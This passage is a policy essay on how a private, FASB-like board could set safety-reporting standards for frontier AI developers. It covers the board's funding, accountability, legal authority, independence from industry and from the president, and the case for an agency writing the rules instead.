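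A 9.4% cut like the PCAOB's would take $2.8 million from a $30 million budget, almost the cost of three engineers at Thomas's benchmark. The AI authority overseeing the standard setter could not make a general cut like this without naming unreasonable costs. It could still attack high salaries, as Atkins did at the PCAOB, because pay is a legitimate cost to question. The law could reduce that risk by requiring salaries to be compared with those at AI companies and similar technical bodies, and by keeping the disputed money available until a court or arbitrator decided. Even then, an authority determined to weaken the standard setter could probably make it spend months defending its pay.

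The IFRS Foundation ran a deficit in 2024 after growing quickly on voluntary money. To avoid a similar shortfall, the AI body's fee would rise or fall with its approved budget, and a reserve would cover late payments. A reliable fee could also encourage the body to grow too quickly, so the review of costs would have to check for that. The interim body would have no such fee, so it should keep enough of its grant, perhaps six months' spending, to finish its work or hand that work to another organisation if no law passed.

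### Would the body answer to anyone?

People who disagree with the board could fairly object that voters did not choose its members and could not remove them. But the authority could reject the board's standards, ask it to act, and withdraw recognition if it failed the legal criteria. GAO could also report on the board's independence every year, as the FRONTIER Act would have it do for verifiers.

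These checks would work better against bad standards than against mediocre board members. A member who was merely slow or unimaginative could stay for seven years. Shorter terms would make weak members easier to replace but would give strong ones more reason to please whoever could reappoint them. An outside review every three years could put pressure on a slow board without giving anyone a new way to dismiss its members.

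### Can a private board write rules that bind developers?

A court might object to a private body setting binding rules, even if it would accept voluntary ones. The main answer to this objection is that the authority would have to approve the rules. Thomas says some courts have suggested the government must also be able to edit a private body's rules, which this design would allow. The authority would therefore have more formal control than the SEC exercises over FASB.

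If the courts still rejected the arrangement, Congress could require developers either to follow the standards or to explain publicly why they had not. An explanation is easier to fake than compliance, but readers could at least see which developers had refused to disclose information that others had disclosed.

### Could it understand the industry without depending on it?

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the expertise needed to test frontier models has become concentrated in private companies, and that outside testers usually get access at a company's discretion and under a non-disclosure agreement. Bessent told a House committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But his department had helped develop a plan that would give the industry a role in setting safety standards.

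A reporting standard setter needs less access than a body that tests models, because it mostly needs to see what developers report, what they leave out and whether readers understand the reports. The law could let its staff, bound by the same secrecy rules as officials, read the unredacted safety reports that developers file with the government. The staff could then see, for example, that three developers had counted failed tests in three different ways.

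Employees on loan from developers could still advise on technical details, as Thomas suggests, but they should not vote or draft the final text. The board would publish their names and employers. They would probably influence the standards anyway, because they would know more than most of the people around them. The board could reduce that advantage over time by hiring engineers who had left the industry and requiring them to sell their shares.

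### Why not let an agency write the rules itself?

The strongest objection to a private standard setter is that a government agency could make binding rules without a private body's legal difficulties, and without trustees to appoint or approve. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would review them every year. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones, though CAISI would need enough staff to keep up.

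In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for federal minimum standards that define adequate safety. It says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Elected governments should decide how much danger is acceptable, because that is a political question. An AI reporting board's job would be to make sure that readers could tell whether a model met the government's requirement. The board should not decide whether the model is safe enough to release, just as FASB does not decide whether a company makes enough profit.

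Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing detailed technical standards in law, because good practice will change. An agency could write and update those details itself if it had enough expert staff. Thomas accepts that Congress could give a regulator special hiring rules, industry funding and faster procedures, but says it has never given all three to a direct regulator.

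If Congress did so, the case for a private board would be much weaker. The board's remaining advantage would be its distance from the president, who can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. A new administration could tell an agency to stop requiring developers to report failed safeguards, and its leaders would have to comply or risk their jobs. With a private board, the administration would have to reject or replace the standard in public, and the board could keep publishing its own version.
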